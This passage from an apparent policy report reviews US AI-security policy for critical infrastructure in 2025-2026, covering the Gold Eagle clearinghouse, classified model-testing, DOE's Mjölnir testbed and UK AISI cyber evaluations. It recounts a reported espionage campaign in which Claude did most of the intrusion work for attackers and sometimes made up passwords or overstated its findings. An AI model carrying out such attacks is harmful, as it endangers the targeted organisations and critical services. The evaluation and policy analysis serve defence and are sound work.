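
DHS agreed with GAO's recommendation. In a letter of 2 December 2024, it promised more guidance, including scores for both consequences and likelihood, and estimated that it would finish by 31 March 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due. DHS said it had already discussed the new approach at a workshop and would keep working on it with the agencies before their deadline at the end of January. As of February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with completion expected in March 2027.

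## What replaced the assessments, and what attackers have done with AI since, 2025 to 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the requirement for agencies to assess AI risks in their sectors, with the second round of assessments due at the end of that month. On 23 January, a new order required officials to review what agencies had done under the old one and undo whatever conflicted with the new AI policy. By April, CISA had marked its roadmap as archived.

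The revocation ended the duty to assess AI every year, but agencies could still choose to. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, noted in its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 that its role as an SRMA comes from an act of Congress. GAO did not mention in its 2026 update whether any agency had submitted a second assessment.

According to the same update, DHS blamed its delay in fixing the guidance on a different order, from March 2025, which set off a review of federal policy on preparedness and infrastructure. During the review, DHS paused its work on the April 2024 memorandum that governs how agencies protect the 16 sectors. It told GAO that it expected final guidance for agencies no earlier than June 2026, and that agencies would then need more time to plan and carry it out. The new completion date, 31 March 2027, is exactly two years after the original.

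### The order of June 2026

Trump signed his own order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. The White House published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order has three main parts that affect infrastructure.

The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, working with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for flaws, check whether reported flaws were real, and help decide which to fix first. AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily.

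CISA had the same 30 days to issue directives and guidance, partly to make defensive tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, the tools could include "covered frontier models", which are AI models whose hacking abilities are above a threshold the government sets. This could help the small financial firms that had told the Treasury they couldn't build their own AI defences. But the order doesn't set a target for how many operators to reach, and it makes everything subject to available funds.

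The third part gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of testing how well AI models can hack, with the director of the NSA deciding which models count as covered. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would then choose together which partners got early access.

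| | Section 4.3 (2023) | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Assess the risks of AI in each sector every year | Find and fix software flaws; test advanced models |
| AI of most concern | Systems that infrastructure operators install | Models that are good at hacking |
| Main agency | DHS | Treasury for the clearinghouse, NSA for designating models |
| Obligations on companies | Guidelines, with steps towards making them mandatory | None; the order rules out a licensing requirement for new models |

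The 2026 order is better aimed at attackers' use of AI, because it requires a test of how well models can hack. The test alone doesn't measure uplift, but it provides much of the information needed to do so, and the agencies had nothing like it in 2024.

On the other hand, nobody has to assess each sector any more. A clearinghouse suits problems that sectors share, such as a flaw in a common web server used by banks, hospitals and water plants. It is less suited to judging whether a drone attack on a substation has become more likely, or whether a hospital relies too heavily on one AI supplier. Agencies could at least have raised such questions in the sector assessments, even if they didn't answer them in the first round.

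### Gold Eagle

The Treasury's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July 2026, about two weeks after the deadline. It was taking in and checking vulnerabilities at launch, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Officials were still building a system to pass the results, without leaks, to the people who need them.

Gold Eagle deals with a side effect of AI that the 2024 reports barely discussed. Models have become so good at finding software flaws that the people who fix them are struggling to keep up. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes the software that CISA and the Treasury released in August to help. It sorts incoming reports, removes duplicates and helps with checking whether each flaw is real. Reports that meet the requirements then become cases in VINCE, an existing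 Carnegie Mellon University platform that researchers use to tell software makers about flaws privately. The process is meant to give the makers time to write a fix before criminals learn of the problem.

Suppose AI tools send in 1,000 reports a week, of which 600 are duplicates and 300 are wrong. Software that removes those 900 saves a great deal of work. But if the analysts can only handle 40 of the remaining 100, the backlog still grows by 60 a week, and after ten weeks 600 real flaws are waiting. (These numbers are invented.)

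Katie Moussouris, a longtime expert on vulnerability disclosure, raised roughly this concern in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). She said the Carnegie Mellon team can't afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size. A central store of unfixed flaws is also an obvious target for hackers, who could steal them all at once instead of breaking into a thousand separate projects.

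Others doubted that the government needed to build it. Alex Stamos, the security chief of an AI coding security firm, argued that companies were already doing the job well, and that the government should restaff CISA rather than recreate its work at the Treasury. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard had all launched their own projects within a few months. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is unusually good at hacking. This helps explain why the Treasury is in charge, but the experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive thought the Treasury lacked the expertise and the relationships with researchers.

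The same experts were more positive about Gold Eagle's potential to tell operators which fixes matter. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, which a small water company usually doesn't. Many industrial systems are also custom-built and hard to patch, so the useful advice may be to disconnect a machine or limit who can access it.

The clearinghouse depends on companies volunteering information. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* quotes Shane Barney, a former federal security official, as saying there was little detail on how the government would protect companies that report their own flaws. A 2015 law shields firms from some lawsuits when they share information on cyber threats. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that these protections would expire on 30 September 2026 unless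 Congress renewed them. A senior official told reporters in July that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

Moussouris also advised the Treasury to record a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". For Gold Eagle, a reasonable baseline would be the average time from the report of a flaw to the day most operators have installed the fix, measured before and after the clearinghouse opened.

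CISA also followed the order with a binding directive to federal civilian agencies. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) says the directive encourages them to fix flaws in order of demonstrable risk and exploitability. This is a small step towards the ranking by likelihood that GAO found missing in 2024. But such directives generally don't apply to private companies, so a community bank can copy the approach but gets no tools or models from the directive.

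### The unpublished testing framework

The framework for testing models met its deadline of 1 August 2026. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

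The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then withheld key documents anyway, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in the autumn.

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of which models can break into which systems would help criminals. But the tests can stay secret even if the rules for running them are public, and a utility trying to judge how much to worry about AI can't learn anything from a classified score. The 2024 sector assessments had a similar problem, although GAO could at least read them and publish totals.

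It's also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The Record reported that in June 2026, the same month as the order, the administration forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model, Claude Fable 5, offline because of security worries. The administration relaxed the restriction some weeks later.

### Energy turns to testing

In 2024 the Department of Energy promised to update its interim risk assessment by the end of the year. Its more recent work on AI is mostly about building and testing technology. The department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* divides the main programme, AI-FORTS, into three "pillars".

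"Secure From AI" aims to defend energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI. "Secure With AI" covers tools that help defenders, such as software that detects unusual activity on a control network. "Secure AI" aims to protect the AI systems that utilities run. The first and last correspond to CISA's categories of attacks using AI and attacks targeting AI systems. No pillar is devoted to AI failures that occur without an attacker, although the programme aims to make AI in energy systems trustworthy.

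Work under the first pillar is supposed to include methods for evaluating and stress-testing AI-enabled threats. If the Department of Energy builds these, they could provide the measurement that its 2024 assessment lacked. For now, the department says that attackers are increasingly using language models to exploit weaknesses, including in critical infrastructure, but it gives no figures or cases.

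The testing that the Department of Energy has described in most detail belongs to the third pillar. *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes the Mjölnir testbed, which the department's cybersecurity office and the laboratory launched in April 2026. Utilities and their suppliers upload an AI model, and the platform attacks it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how it performs when something goes wrong.

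Suppose a utility is choosing between two models that forecast electricity demand, both accurate in normal conditions. When the testbed tampers with the input data, one model's forecasts are off by 3% and the other's by 25%. The utility has a good reason to buy the first, and it can estimate how much spare generating capacity it would need if someone attacked the second.

Mjölnir provides better evidence about AI that utilities install than the 2024 assessments did, because its numbers let utilities compare models directly. But the testbed doesn't measure attackers' use of AI. It also assumes that someone is attacking the model, so utilities still have to judge how often that will happen.

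### Less time to install fixes

In 2024, Treasury's interviewees worried that AI would let attackers exploit new flaws before banks could fix them. The security firm Mandiant said in March 2026 that fixes were arriving, on average, seven days after the attacks that exploited the flaws. Hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

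Faster patching alone can't protect a bank from a flaw that has no fix yet. Until a fix is available, the bank has to rely on other defences, such as limiting how far an intruder can move through its network. New York's financial regulator has still recommended that firms review whether they need to find and fix flaws more quickly.

The seven-day figure is consistent with the interviewees' worry, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to AI. It is an average over all attackers, including those who don't use AI, and skilled hackers were exploiting unknown flaws long before language models existed.

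### An espionage campaign with about thirty targets

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the year's best-known case of AI misuse, which it had found by monitoring its own service. The company said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world. The targets included financial institutions and chemical manufacturers, which both belong to critical infrastructure sectors, as well as technology companies and government agencies.

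Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported finding secret information that was already public, and these mistakes slowed the attackers down.

The campaign supports the sector agencies' prediction to CISA in early 2024 that AI would mostly "expand and enhance" existing tactics. The attackers relied mainly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download, and AI let a few people run them against many targets. If Claude really did 80 to 90% of the work, the same staff could in principle have covered five to ten times as many targets. That is probably an overestimate, because people also had to set up the system and check its output.

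The case is weaker evidence for the Treasury's claim that AI gives ordinary attackers abilities that only the best-resourced used to have, because a state-sponsored group is already well resourced. It shows that such a group found AI worth using, but not whether a mid-sized criminal gang could have done the same.

It also does not measure how much, if at all, Claude raised the group's success rate. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have breached without Claude. It might have breached just as many, but more slowly. Anthropic described the harm as theft of information and did not report that the group had interrupted a bank's payments or a chemical plant's production.

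Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, and a story about Claude's hacking skill is both embarrassing and flattering to the company. But it had access to the attackers' conversations with the model, which gave it a much better view of how attackers use AI than the Treasury's interviewees had.

### A simulated industrial network

Researchers can use simulated networks to test what AI models are able to do, without waiting for a real attack. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs several of these simulations. One, called Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system, so it tests the kind of attack on operational technology (OT) that concerned the Department of Energy.

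AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers an early version of Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The model could not complete the Cooling Tower simulation. AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office-type computers, not on its industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, and no model had succeeded by early May, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

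Later that month AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer version also completed a longer simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the early version. This second attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a person about 20 hours.

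Because the model made only ten attempts, three of them successful, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 7% rate matters if an attacker can retry with little effort, since it gives about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

A real attacker may not get ten attempts. At a power company, a clumsy first attempt might alert the staff, who could then lock the intruder out. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI said it therefore could not be sure whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, and planned to build simulations with active monitoring and defenders.

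The result supports the Energy Department's expectation that AI would extend what attackers can do, and it is the first measurement described here that involves industrial controls. It also goes somewhat beyond what many of the Treasury's interviewees expected, which was that AI would at first affect only less sophisticated malware. In 2024 Crichton and colleagues warned that AI agents might soon be able to carry out cyber attacks, and by May 2026 one could do so from start to finish on a simple industrial network.

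However, AISI tested the model alone, not people using it. To learn whether AI helps novices more than experts, researchers would have to ask both groups to attack the same simulated plant, with and without the model, and compare the four success rates. A novice would probably fail at Cooling Tower without help, so a model that can complete it alone might help them a great deal. An expert might succeed either way and mainly save time.

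These results are also going out of date quickly. METR, a research nonprofit, had estimated that the length of software tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.2 months, and AISI found that the length of cyber tasks was doubling at close to that rate. If that pace continued from May 2026, models would be able to complete tasks about three times as long by December.
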